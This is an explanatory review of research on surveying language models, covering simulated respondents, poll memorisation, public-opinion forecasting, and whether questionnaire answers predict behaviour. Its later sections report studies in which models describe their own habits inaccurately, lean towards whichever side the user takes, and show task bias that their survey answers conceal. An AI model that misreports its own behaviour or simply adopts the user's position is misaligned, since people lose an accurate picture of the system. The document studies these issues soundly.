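On the work performance questions, the average similarity coefficient was 0.83, compared with 0.37 by chance, and all 30 models with a usable result clearly beat chance. On the engagement questions, the average was 0.86, but shuffling the labels still gave 0.76, and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. On the questions about attitudes to change, only 16 models beat chance. A high coefficient can therefore depend more on the questionnaire than on the model.

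Where the structure of the simulated answers differed from that of people's answers, the simulated answers were usually too coherent. Scales for related but distinct things, such as different aspects of work performance, should be distinguishable from each other. In the simulated data, 67% of the pairs of scales failed a standard test of this, compared with 33% in the human data. The indirect effect of attitudes to change on performance, through engagement, was 0.16 in people and 0.42 in the median model.

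The best language model scored 0.81 on the audit's overall measure of similarity to the human data, compared with 0.89 for the real answers of the same 100 people. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that reproduces the distribution of answers to each question and the correlations between them, scored 0.82. The researchers had fitted it to other employees' answers to the same questions, and the language models were not given those answers. Even so, its score shows that a method with no opinions can closely match the structure of human answers.

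Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's October 2026 follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid*, compared 47 ordinary models with 14 "decision models", which return a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of writing text. The decision models came much closer to the human toplines when their probabilities were averaged than when their answers were rounded to a single point. But 33 of the 47 ordinary models reproduced the pattern of correlations better than any decision model. This resembles the problem in the two-question table, because a decision model produces a separate distribution for each question, while an ordinary model writes all 68 answers in one text and can take earlier answers into account. The researchers caution that the two kinds of model also received different prompts.

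In five of ten product lines, the latest release scored clearly below an earlier one, and it didn't score clearly above an earlier one in any of them. The follow-up also revised the scoring of reverse-keyed questions, which changed the models' ranking but not the first audit's main conclusion. It found that a second sample of 100 real employees scored below the best models, so with samples of this size the overall measure can't be used to tell whether the best models are as good as real respondents.

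A model can also match a group's overall opinions while misrepresenting its subgroups. For example, it might give the correct split for women while making young women too liberal and older women too conservative. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) tested GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models on questions about abortion and unauthorised immigrants. Accuracy at one level of grouping did not carry over to others, and the models underrepresented minority opinions within groups.

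Li and colleagues suggest that the models learn to give the most common answer. If a share p of a group says yes and the model says yes with probability q, it matches a randomly chosen member with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If 60% of a group would answer yes, a model that guesses yes 60% of the time will be right 52% of the time, while a model that always guesses yes will be right 60% of the time. A model rewarded for correct guesses should therefore attribute the majority view to every member of the group. Pretraining instead favours probabilities that match the actual frequencies, so this explanation is more plausible for the later stages of training.

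When a prompt describes a person in a few lines, a model can produce answers for that person that are more coherent than real people's. These simulated answers aren't evidence of the model's own outlook, but they do affect how much we should infer from coherence. *Utility Engineering* counts coherent answers as evidence of values, while the audits count excessive coherence as an error in imitating people. A researcher who finds that a model's own answers are highly coherent still has to rule out that the model makes any respondent coherent, whatever views the prompt assigns.

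## Could the match come from memorised polls or knowledge of public opinion?

Pollsters publish their questions and results, and newspapers, textbooks and websites repeat them. Some of this text ends up in language models' training data. A model is contaminated if its training data include test questions or their results. A contaminated model can match a poll without having any opinion of its own. A model can also match a poll that was never in its training data, because the data contain much else about what people think.

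### Four things a model may have learned

Suppose a pollster asks Americans whether the government should guarantee everyone a job, and 60% say yes. The model's training data could contain the wording of the question, the published 60% figure, or results from earlier rounds of the same survey. The data will almost certainly contain general information about what different groups think of work and government.

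Familiarity with a question's wording is the weakest reason to doubt that a model's answer is its own opinion, since a person who has heard a question before can still answer it sincerely. But the model may have learned a response to that particular wording, so the researcher needs to check that it gives the same answer when the question is reworded.

Memorising a poll's overall result is a more serious problem. A model that reproduces the 60% figure from memory is like the lookup table in the earlier example, so its match isn't evidence for or against it having an opinion.

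Earlier waves of a survey have the same effect but are harder to detect. Many pollsters repeat their questions for years, and opinion often moves slowly. If 61% said yes in 2022 and 60% in 2024, a model trained on those results can come close to the 2026 figure, even though that figure came out after training ended.

A model can use general knowledge to predict answers to a question that no pollster has asked. It may have learned that Democrats favour government programmes more than Republicans do, and roughly how many Americans support each party. Using this knowledge isn't contamination, and it is helpful for forecasting polls, but it is still a rival explanation of the match. A political scientist who correctly predicts that 60% of Americans will support a job guarantee has shown knowledge of public opinion, and would make the same prediction whether they supported or opposed the policy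 themselves.

Showing that a poll was absent from the training data only rules out that poll as the source of the model's knowledge of other people's opinions. It doesn't make a match evidence that the model has an opinion of its own.

### Holding a view and estimating one

How other people answer determines whether an estimate of public opinion is right, but not whether a view is. Someone who opposes a job guarantee has made no mistake if 60% of people support it. In a language model, the estimate and the view can differ, and how a researcher asks the question affects which one the answer resembles.

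Meister and colleagues measured how much better models describe a group's answers than produce them. They compared written percentages with a string of 30 answers, as if 30 members of the group had replied, and defined a "knowledge-to-simulation gap":

gap = (error of the 30 answers) / (error of the written percentages) − 1

GPT-4's average error was 0.278 with the string and 0.229 with percentages, so it was about 21% higher with the string. Anthropic's Opus model had the largest gap, at 44%. Part of each gap may be sampling noise, because even 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would have an average error of 0.115.

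GPT-4's first-token probabilities evidently also carried information about the group, but in a distorted form. Temperature scaling, which spreads overconfident probabilities more evenly, halved their error to 0.273.

Meister's group also asked crowd workers to estimate how Democrats, Republicans and other groups would answer. A worker who accurately estimates Republican opinion isn't necessarily a Republican. Similarly, a model's estimate of a group's opinion shouldn't be taken as the model's own opinion, but some studies treat it that way. In their 2025 study, Liu and colleagues use written percentages to represent "LLMs' opinion distribution" because Meister's group had found this method the most accurate, but Meister's group had measured how accurately it described people's opinions.

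Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that tuned assistants estimate well because a helpful assistant answers factual questions from what it has learned. That knowledge seems to come from pretraining, since their base models matched or beat an even split in most settings. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated best, with an average error of 0.142, compared with 0.271 for an even split. But the 59 questions came from a 2019 Pew survey on the economy, and the models' training data ran to 2024 or 2025, so we can't tell from these results whether the estimates came from knowledge of Americans or memory of Pew's tables.

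### A direct estimate against simulated respondents

If a match showed that a model had successfully imitated individual people, a model that imitates nobody should match the survey less closely. Doudkin (2026) tested this in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*. Doudkin works for Minds AI Labs and discloses a commercial interest in simulated survey panels, though the results count against the way companies usually validate such panels.

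The main comparison used three questions that let people choose several options. Two of the questions came from an American election study and one from a European Union survey in Germany. Three models answered each question as up to 500 simulated people, each described only by four demographic facts. Doudkin also asked the same models, without simulating people, to estimate what percentage of the population chose each option, and averaged about 20 of these estimates.

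The direct estimates were closer to the published results than the simulated responses were in all nine comparisons. They were off by an average of 6.27 percentage points per option, compared with 12.39 for the simulated responses. A single direct estimate was nearly as good, at 6.45. Often, no simulated respondent chose a particular option at all. For two of five models, for example, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, although 22.1% of real respondents had.

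When the simulated people gave a probability for each option instead of ticking boxes, their answers were more accurate than the direct estimate in four of the nine comparisons. Their average error was 5.34, after a correction for the German question, which allowed only two choices. Doudkin's conclusion doesn't depend on which method is more accurate. A researcher can closely match published totals without simulating any individual, so a close match isn't proof that the simulation worked.

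Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found a similar advantage on a larger set of questions. They asked GPT-4o mini 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, for 20 combinations of race, gender and ideology. Asking the model directly for the distribution was more accurate than simulating 20 answers in 77.3% of the 1,680 cases. They note that the survey data came out in March 2023, seven months before the model's training cutoff, so the model may have learned from published summaries.

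### Asking for the published table

The simplest test for memorisation is to ask the model for the survey results. Doudkin asked each of three models for the results of six questions, ten times per question. Each request named the survey, the wave and the question, and allowed "unknown" as an answer. All 180 responses were refusals stating that the model couldn't reliably recall the figures.

Doudkin then removed the "unknown" option and asked for the model's best recollection. Two models that had just declined to recall the table now complied, with average errors of 7.11 and 7.27 points. These were somewhat lower than their errors of 7.65 and 8.84 with a neutral request that didn't name the survey. Doudkin interprets this as a possible weak effect of memory. Another explanation is that naming the survey gave the models more information about when and how the pollster had asked the questions.

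The models clearly weren't copying a table. In one of the American surveys, 3.9% of people said they had been the victim of a crime, but the estimate was 8.4% with the neutral request and 10.1% when the request named the survey. When Doudkin asked where the estimates came from, 30 of the 90 replies named the right organisation or survey. None did so for the American election study, for which the replies often credited Pew instead.

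A model's failure to recall poll results doesn't rule out contamination. Developers train assistants to avoid stating figures they can't support, so a refusal may reflect this training rather than a lack of knowledge. Repeated exposure to a result can also make nearby numbers more probable without letting the model reproduce the exact figure or its source. And a model might adjust a roughly remembered national figure for the group in the question. If the published national figure is 60%, for example, the model might start from "about 60" and answer 64% for the group. It would fail a test of exact recall, even though most of its accuracy came from the poll.

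Errors in a model's predictions show that it didn't recall the survey results perfectly, but it may still have remembered them roughly. This weakens a common argument against memorisation. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) argues that memorised survey figures would produce nearly exact predictions for each country, and uses several tests to look for this pattern. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025), which predicted votes in Germany's 2017 election, also treats large errors as evidence against strong contamination, but draws the safer conclusion that exposure to the results could still have helped indirectly.

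### What is a simulated respondent worth?

A better test uses polls that didn't exist when the model was trained. The largest such study, *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), measures accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would predict the population's answers equally well.

They begin with the error of a real sample. If a share θ of the population chooses each option, the expected squared error from asking one random person is

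V = sum of θ(1 − θ) over all options

and the error from asking n people is V/n. If G is the model's average squared error over a set of questions, and V is also averaged over that set, the model is worth

r = V/G

respondents. For example, suppose 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, and the model predicts 70/30. Then V = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The prediction is off by 0.1 on each option, so G = 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and r = 0.48/0.02 = 24. A poll of 24 people would typically also be about ten points off. Because the errors are squared, halving the error quadruples the worth, and a prediction of 65/35 would be worth 96 respondents.

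Bang and colleagues tested 16 models, without access to search, on 961 questions from seven older survey programmes. Most received a prompt that began "You are estimating the results of real opinion surveys", while the three smallest answered as individuals and the researchers adjusted their token probabilities. Over all the questions, the models' estimates were as accurate as a poll of between 6 and 23 respondents, depending on the model. Assuming an even split across the answer options was as accurate as a poll of about 4 respondents, and using another population's real answer to the same question was as accurate as a poll of about 10.

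The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was most accurate on the General Social Survey, a long-running and widely cited American survey. Its estimates for 21 questions from this survey were as accurate as a sample of 345 respondents, compared with 13 to 79 respondents for the other six survey programmes. On a question that splits 60/40, a sample of 345 has a typical error of 2.6 points, and a sample of 79 has a typical error of 5.5 points. Bang and colleagues write that the result "suggests possible memorization".

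Twenty-one questions is a small set. There were originally 41, but GPT-6 Astra failed to return answers to a batch of 20, so the researchers dropped those for every model. If all 21 questions split 60/40, for example, the squared errors behind a worth of 345 add up to only 0.029. One more ten-point miss would add 0.02 and reduce the worth to about 205. But reducing it to 79 would take about five such misses, so bad luck with one or two questions can't easily explain the gap.

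The more obvious differences between the surveys don't explain Claude Fable 5.2's higher score on the General Social Survey either. An even split was worth 7.3 respondents on both that survey and the European Social Survey, but the model was worth only 45 on the European one. American opinion is well documented online, but the Pew questions in OpinionQA are also American, and the model was worth 79 on those. Knowledge of earlier waves may not be enough to explain the score. In a separate analysis of the General Social Survey, the 2016 and 2018 results were worth 75 respondents as predictions of the 2021 and 2022 results.

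Memory of the actual results is therefore a plausible explanation for the 345, but it applies to only one model and one survey. GPT-6 Astra's figure was 56 on the same questions and 38 on its next-best programme. The smallest model had no advantage on those questions.

### Polls conducted after training

Bang and colleagues also collected 250 questions from polls that began between 1 October and 6 November 2026. The commercial models' self-reported training cutoffs ranged from June 2024 to June 2026, and the open models were all released before October. On these post-cutoff polls, the models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents, and their ranking was almost the same as on the older surveys (rank correlation 0.98).

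This is strong evidence that the models can predict poll results they have never seen, but weaker evidence that memorisation didn't affect the older scores. Larger models tend to memorise more and predict better, so the models' ranking could stay the same even if memorisation had raised many of the older scores.

The rise in scores doesn't settle the question either, because the new polls cover different places. Of the 250 new questions, 149 come from the United States and most of the others from Britain, Australia and Canada. The older set includes many questions from Africa and Latin America, where even the best model was worth only 17 respondents. Bang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to geography.

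A fairer comparison is between old and new American questions. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 79 respondents on the old Pew questions and 54 on the new American polls, even though an even split did better on the new ones (4.6 against 3.0). GPT-6 Astra improved from 38 to 44. We would expect Claude Fable 5.2's drop if it had memorised some of Pew's results, but the topics also changed, with most of the new polls covering politics around an election.

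Testing models on polls taken after their training cutoffs also doesn't rule out help from earlier polls that asked the same questions. In a weekly American poll from the same period, the best model was worth 75 respondents on questions that appeared in more than one report and 28 on those that appeared only once. For repeated questions, the previous result alone, typically 12 days old, was worth 286. In the main set of 250 questions, removing 16 regular tracking questions, such as presidential approval, lowered the best model's worth only from 49 to 48. Pollsters may still have asked some of the other questions in similar words before the models' cutoffs.

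Liu's 2025 study used 75 questions shared by three waves of the World Values Survey and found that GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers were closest to the latest wave. The models were evidently not just repeating older results. But the latest wave was public before developers trained them, so the match could come from memorised results or from knowledge of current opinion.

Other results from Bang's group show that the models' answers closely followed information about other people. When the prompt included real results for half of a weekly poll, Claude Fable 5.2's worth on the other half rose from about 31 to 50 respondents. When the prompt included the national result, the model's worth in predicting the answers of subgroups such as women or Republicans rose from 27 to 163. Such information should help a forecaster, but a person stating their own view has no reason to change it after learning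 how others answered a different question.

The models also made similar mistakes. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Bang and colleagues suspect that all the models draw on much the same public record. Models may therefore agree on a survey because they share sources rather than values.

Some shared mistakes look like political sympathies. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) analysed daily predictions that models made during the 2024 American election campaign. All nine set-ups it compared overestimated how many people viewed Kamala Harris favourably. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls. Internet access did not consistently help.

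Overestimating Harris's support does not show that the models favoured her. People often overestimate how many others share their views, but a model would make the same mistake if Harris's supporters had written more of its training text. Even if the models' estimates were biased, they were still estimates of public opinion. These models are also now old.

### Unpublished groups and unfamiliar questions

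Researchers can also use unpublished results without waiting for a new poll. Doudkin used individual records from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study to calculate results for narrow groups, such as Southern men aged 18 to 29 with no education beyond high school. The question was about events people had experienced, such as marriage or a visit to an emergency room. The national figures were public, but nobody had published the results for these groups.

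A model that had memorised only the national table would miss the results for the three groups by an average of 7.00 points. Doudkin picked groups that differed strongly from the country as a whole, so a model with real knowledge of them should have done better. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini missed by 7.47 points when they estimated the groups' answers directly, and simulated respondents missed by 7.65, even when Doudkin counted only the better of two ways of asking. Good scores on the national figures would have hidden this failure.

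A follow-up with 30 groups gave more favourable results. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash still did worse than the national table, but they predicted well which groups were more likely to choose each option. For the typical option, the correlation between simulated and real group differences was 0.79 for one model and 0.86 for the other. On a question about media use, two of four models beat the national table.

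The strongest current models seem to contain more information about groups. In the weekly poll that Bang's group studied, using the real national result as the prediction for every subgroup was as accurate as surveying 15 people. Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were as accurate as surveying 27, even though it wasn't given the national result. It can't have memorised these figures, because the poll took place after its training.

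Doudkin tested the effect of familiar wording by paraphrasing the question and all its options, so that "visited an emergency room" became "went to a hospital emergency department". Asking for probabilities still worked better than asking simulated people to tick boxes in five of six comparisons. In the published figures, the average error of the probability answers went from about 8.1 to 7.3 points after paraphrasing. The models' accuracy on these groups apparently didn't depend on the exact wording. Paraphrasing can't rule out memory of the results, though, because a model may connect the new wording with the original results.

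Questions without a polling history are a harder test. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, then put the questions to 2,000 Americans and to GPT-5.2, which answered as each of these people. The study comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so stands to gain if simulated ones fail. On the 52 questions with a single answer, the average error was 14.5 points; it was 12.1 points on politics and 23.4 on health care. By contrast, an earlier Verasight study had reported errors within four points on frequently asked political questions.

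The difference suggests that a question's polling history helps, but the two studies used different questions and models. Predictions were also accurate for some unusual questions. The error was only 3.8 points on whether people would like to visit a hypothetical theme park called "Trump Land", a question that is unlikely to have been polled before. However, the prompt stated how each person had voted in 2024, so a model could infer the answer from what it had learned about Trump voters' tastes. The error was 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones, where knowing a person's party is little help in predicting the answer.

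### How much is memory?

Nobody in these studies got a model to reproduce a published poll table. The best evidence of memorised results is Claude Fable 5.2's score on the General Social Survey, and the improvement under forced recall is much weaker evidence. Even when a model can't recite the results, memorisation remains possible if the poll was public before training ended. That was the case in the original work with OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA.

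The evidence that models have general knowledge of public opinion is much stronger than the evidence that they have memorised polls, at least for Americans and for the best current models. The difference matters a great deal for forecasting polls, because memorised answers are useless for a truly new question. It matters less for claims about a model's own opinion, because either can produce a match when the model has no view.

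Knowledge of public opinion explains matches better than it explains mismatches. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested almost never chose a strong economy over a good democracy, which would be a very poor forecast of American opinion. When a model can estimate that the public is split 60/40 but gives the same answer every time it is asked for its own view, that answer isn't a report of that split. It could still come from the question's format or from training in how an assistant should reply, and a match with the public doesn't help distinguish these from an opinion.

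## Do survey answers predict how a model writes and advises?

People ask chatbots to draft speeches, write references for students, suggest neighbourhoods or advise on quarrels at work, but rarely to answer opinion polls. A questionnaire has ecological validity for language models if its scores predict how the models do such tasks.

Models have reversed about a third of their Political Compass positions when asked to write free-text answers, but those answers still addressed the questionnaire's propositions. A harder test of whether survey answers predict how a model writes and advises uses tasks that never mention the survey question.

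### Three questionnaires and three tasks

Jung and colleagues gave 17 models, from the tiny Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, three questionnaires that psychologists use on people. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory has 22 statements, some openly hostile to women and others flattering but condescending. The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale has eight questions about Black Americans, such as whether they would be as well off as white people if they tried harder. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items on care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity.

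The researchers first checked reliability by rewording every item, reversing the answer options, and ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon. Models usually kept more than 80% of their answers when the punctuation changed. Rewording had a larger effect, and on the sexism test models kept only 41 to 74% of their answers. The researchers compared the models' consistency with that of 144 Americans who took both versions, after excluding six who failed attention checks, and found it acceptable.

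Reversing the order of the options badly affected some models, though earlier research suggests it should hardly affect people. On the sexism test, Llama 3.1 8B kept 27% of its answers and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19%, while Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91%. On the racism scale, Gemma 3 1B kept every answer when the punctuation changed but none when the options were reversed. We would expect this from a model that picks a position on the list regardless of the statement. Jung and colleagues describe the overall reliability as moderate.

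The researchers then tested convergent validity, which is whether scores on different tests relate to each other as theory predicts. Among people, sexism and racism tend to go together, as do respect for authority and condescending views of women, while people who are hostile to women tend to care less about fairness. The models' scores followed all three patterns, with rank correlations of 0.47, 0.43 and −0.37. The researchers take this as confirmation of convergent validity, but the evidence is weak because with 17 models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.47 runs from about −0.01 to 0.78.

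To test whether questionnaire answers predict behavior in realistic use (ecological validity), the researchers paired each questionnaire with a task on the same topic. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for 24 women, all called Kelly, and 24 men, all called Joseph, with the same ages and occupations. The researchers then counted words that human referees use more for one sex, such as "leader" for men and "warm" for women.

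In the racism test, the models recommended five neighbourhoods from a list of 20 to a white or a Black person moving to one of ten American cities. An index of seven indicators, including income, rent and unemployment, measured how well off each neighbourhood was. The racism score was the index for the neighbourhoods recommended to white users minus the index for those recommended to Black users.

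For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether an employee should keep quiet about an event because the boss wants to exclude some colleagues. GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured the moral value at stake. Its judgement matched the human label on 88 of 100 sampled answers.

No questionnaire predicted behaviour well across the 16 models analysed (one more was excluded because it followed the task instructions too poorly). The correlations between test and task were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, in some cases strongly, so the models with the least prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in the task. In housing, larger models usually gave less racist answers than smaller ones from the same family but treated the two groups more unequally. The gap was 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 3.21 for the 72B version, the latter equivalent to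 almost half a standard deviation on each of the seven indicators.

Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers behaviour learned in safety training, while a routine request for a reference does not. They suspect that the closed answer format also contributes to the mismatch between survey answers and behaviour. Earlier studies did find links between these attitudes and behaviour in people. For instance, people who score higher on the sexism inventory judge female job applicants more harshly.

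### Do the tasks measure prejudice?

A weak correlation may mean that the questionnaire measures the construct poorly, or that the task does. In *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025) argue that researchers lack principled criteria for choosing a test of bias and for judging when its results will carry over to real users. Each of the three tasks has a problem of this kind.

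The letter task compares word frequencies using odds ratios. If words from a "male" list make up 3% of the words in letters about men and 2% of those in letters about women, the ratio is (0.03/0.97)/(0.02/0.98), or about 1.5. The sexism score is the average ratio over five word lists, and a score above 1 indicates stereotyping. But one of the "female" lists includes "him" and "her" and leaves out "his". Since "her" is the counterpart of both "him" and "his", letters about women will contain more words from that list even if they are otherwise identical to letters about men.

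Suppose a 300-word letter about Joseph uses "his" ten times, "him" twice and other words from that list six times. Changing only the name and pronouns to a woman's raises the count from 8 to 18, for a ratio of 2.3. If the other four ratios are exactly 1, the letter scores about 1.27. The models' actual scores ranged from 1.42 to 1.75, so grammar could account for much of the apparent sexism. A model that repeats the person's name instead of using pronouns would look less sexist.

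The housing task measures knowledge as well as prejudice. A model can steer Black users towards poorer areas only if it has learned something about the neighbourhoods. Gemma 3 1B had a gap of almost zero (0.01), perhaps because it had learned too little about them to discriminate. Larger models have probably learned more about cities and about which questionnaire answers people find acceptable. That alone could produce a negative correlation between racist answers and unequal recommendations. The inequality would still be real and harmful, but the correlation wouldn't show that less racist answers go with more racist attitudes.

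In one dilemma about care, a beloved dog has seriously injured a child, and the owner must decide whether to put it down. The scoring counts advice to spare the dog as going against care, but someone who cares deeply about suffering could give either answer. In a dilemma about purity, the scoring counts advice to confront a friend who refuses to wash as favoring purity, although avoiding the friend could express just as much disgust.

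How much these problems matter depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who wants to know whether a model recommends worse neighbourhoods to Black users can measure that directly, and now knows that the racism scale is no substitute. A researcher who wants to know whether the scale measures a racist disposition needs a task where the model's responses depend on that disposition and little else. Jung and colleagues used only one task for each construct, so we can't tell whether another task would have given the same result.

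### A questionnaire written for language models

Survey answers may predict a model's behavior poorly because the questions ask about things that matter to people, such as being truly happy in love, which has no obvious meaning for a chatbot. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this explanation with 300 new items about habits known to differ between chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily and adding unwanted disclaimers.

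The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered each item 30 times in separate conversations. Factor analysis of 240 agree-or-disagree items produced five traits. Responsiveness is adapting to the user and engaging with the request. Deference is staying within the request and withholding judgement, and guardedness is caution about ambiguous requests. Boldness is being original and opinionated, and verbosity is adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help. The same traits appeared when Contreras analysed the other half of the runs, and answers to items on the same trait agreed closely.

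To see how the models behaved, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five responses to each from all 25 models, 2,500 in all. Three AI judges rated every response, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. The table shows correlations across the models. The last column gives the reliability of the human ratings, which is how well two random halves of a model's ratings agree, corrected for the smaller number of ratings in each half.

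| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | Human ratings and AI judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 | |

The average correlation between models' self-descriptions and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Human ratings agreed much better with AI judges' ratings than with the self-descriptions, so the models differed in ways observers could recognise.

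Verbosity was a partial exception, although its interval was wide (−0.18 to 0.70). Models' descriptions of their own verbosity partly matched how much unrequested material people saw in their answers, but models that described themselves as verbose did not clearly write more words (a correlation of 0.12).

This is a good reply to the objection that human questionnaires cause the gap, because the gap remained when the traits came from chatbots' behaviour. The questionnaire format could still be the cause. Contreras also wrote items in which the model chooses between four courses of action in a short scenario. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the agree-or-disagree items about the same habits (average correlation −0.07).

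The study also concerns self-knowledge rather than opinions about the world. A model can have a stable habit and still describe it wrongly, just as a long-winded person can believe they are brief. The result therefore weakens the claim that a questionnaire reveals a model's dispositions, but not the claim that the model has dispositions.

Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was just significant (p = 0.042) in a single test without correction for multiple comparisons. If the difference holds up, using only AI judges would have misled a researcher into concluding that models describe their own helpfulness fairly well.

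### Few models, similar models and noisy ratings

A correlation near zero doesn't have to mean that there is no relationship. Unreliable measurements lower a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the task score)

The reliability of the human verbosity ratings was 0.31, so even a perfect questionnaire would have reached a correlation of only about 0.56. After correcting for unreliability, Contreras estimates the true correlation for verbosity at 0.71, but the correction doesn't narrow the wide interval around the original figure. Unreliable ratings explain the other results less well. The guardedness ratings were the most reliable, allowing a correlation of up to 0.78, yet the observed correlation was slightly negative. The corrected correlations for the four other traits lie between −0.18 and 0.26.

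Correlations also shrink when the models in a study are too alike. Suppose questionnaire scores correlate at 0.6 with behaviour in a varied set of models. In a set whose scores vary only half as much, the correlation drops to about 0.35 if the relationship is otherwise the same. If all the models strongly reject every sexist statement, the correlation can't be calculated, even if they all then write perfectly fair letters.

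In the letter scores of Jung and colleagues, models differed from each other only slightly more than repeated runs of one model did. The standard deviation was about 0.09 between models and typically 0.08 between runs. Averaging over five runs removes most of this noise. By a rough calculation from the published scores, the averages have a reliability of 0.83, which would lower a true correlation of 0.5 only to about 0.46. Run-to-run noise in the letters therefore can't explain why the questionnaire failed to predict them, and it would not turn a positive relationship into a strongly negative one.

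Testing only a few models makes any single estimate of a correlation unreliable, though it doesn't lower the correlation on average. Contreras calculates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of confirming a true correlation of 0.40. Larger samples are possible, at least for questionnaires. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a personality inventory to 244 models from 49 families in *Personality Without Persons?*. With 244 independent models, the interval around a correlation of 0.47 would shrink to between 0.37 and 0.56. But models from one family share much of their training, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

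### Comparing a model with itself

Researchers can avoid the problem of similar models by studying one model at a time. If a questionnaire indicates that a model puts kindness above power, its ordinary answers should show the same order. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for eight open models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*.

Song's group gave each model two questionnaires on values and two on personality. They then took 104 queries that people had sent to chatbots, advice columns or Reddit, each with up to five ready-made replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had filled in the short questionnaires and rated how close the replies were to their own thinking. A reply was linked to a value or trait if people's ratings of it correlated with their scores on that value or trait. Song's group calculated the probability each model assigned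 to each reply and used these probabilities to rank the ten values and five traits.

The two values questionnaires produced similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74 across the eight models, and so did the two personality questionnaires (0.77). But the average correlations with the rankings from the replies were only 0.31 and 0.28 for the values questionnaires, and 0.26 and 0.11 for the personality questionnaires. Individual models varied widely. For the longer personality questionnaire, the correlations ranged from −0.50 to 0.90, though a ranking of only five traits can change a lot by chance.

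The models' scores also grouped by value more clearly on the questionnaires than in their replies. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the value an item measured explained 72% of the variation in scores on the longer values questionnaire, where random grouping would explain 23%. For the replies, the figure was 7%, against 4% for random grouping. Song and colleagues attribute this to the wording of questionnaire items, which often makes plain which value they are about, so a model can give matching answers to related items without any underlying preference that affects its other output.

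Their criterion also has weaknesses. The models didn't write the replies, and a long reply is less probable than a short one because it contains more words. The published formula doesn't adjust for length, so a value could rank low because the replies that express it are long. This could explain some of the disagreement with the questionnaires. In one check, the most probable ready-made reply typically ranked fourth when mixed with ten that the model had written, so at least some of the ready-made replies were plausible answers for these models.

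### What do political essays measure?

Opinion polls are mostly about policy, and the closest everyday task is writing about policy. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built the largest test of this kind, *IssueBench*, from real conversations with chatbots. They extracted 3,916 templates, such as a request for a blog post, and 212 political issues. Each issue has a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one. Combining these gives about 2.49 million prompts, of which the researchers used 636,000. Another model classified each response on a five-point scale from entirely in favour to entirely against.

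The eight models, all from 2024, showed clear tendencies even when the prompt took no side. On at least 70% of issues, more than half of each model's responses fell into the same category, which could be neutral. GPT-4o-mini did this on 180 issues and was consistently positive or negative on 111 of them. It wrote neutrally about the ethics of abortion but favourably about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions.

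IssueBench also does a form of survey matching, using essays instead of ticked answers. For 20 issues, the researchers compared the models with American visitors to a website where volunteers vote on political questions. On all but three issues, the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters, and on ten they were more extreme than either. For example, Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, while the models usually wrote against it. The researchers didn't give the models a questionnaire, so the study can't show whether survey answers would have predicted the essays. The models also differed too little for a correlation across them to be very informative. The average divergence between any two was at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

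When the prompt did take a side, the models mostly took the same side. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive texts on 167 issues when the prompt was positive, and consistently negative texts on 197 issues when the prompt was negative. Chalkidis (2026) argues in *Templated or fully synthetic?* that such requests mostly measure obedience. The study extended the method to requests for information and for the model's opinion, and scored the responses from −2 to 2, where 0 is neutral.

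In one comparison, an AI model wrote realistic prompts as if from a user who favours more immigration. GPT 5.4 mini's responses leaned the same way by 0.78 when the user wanted information, 0.92 for an opinion and 1.82 for help with writing. When the user favoured restrictions, GPT 5.4 mini's writing leaned towards restrictions by 0.85, but its answers to requests for information stayed almost neutral. A researcher could place GPT 5.4 mini on either side of the debate, depending on which user's writing requests they used.

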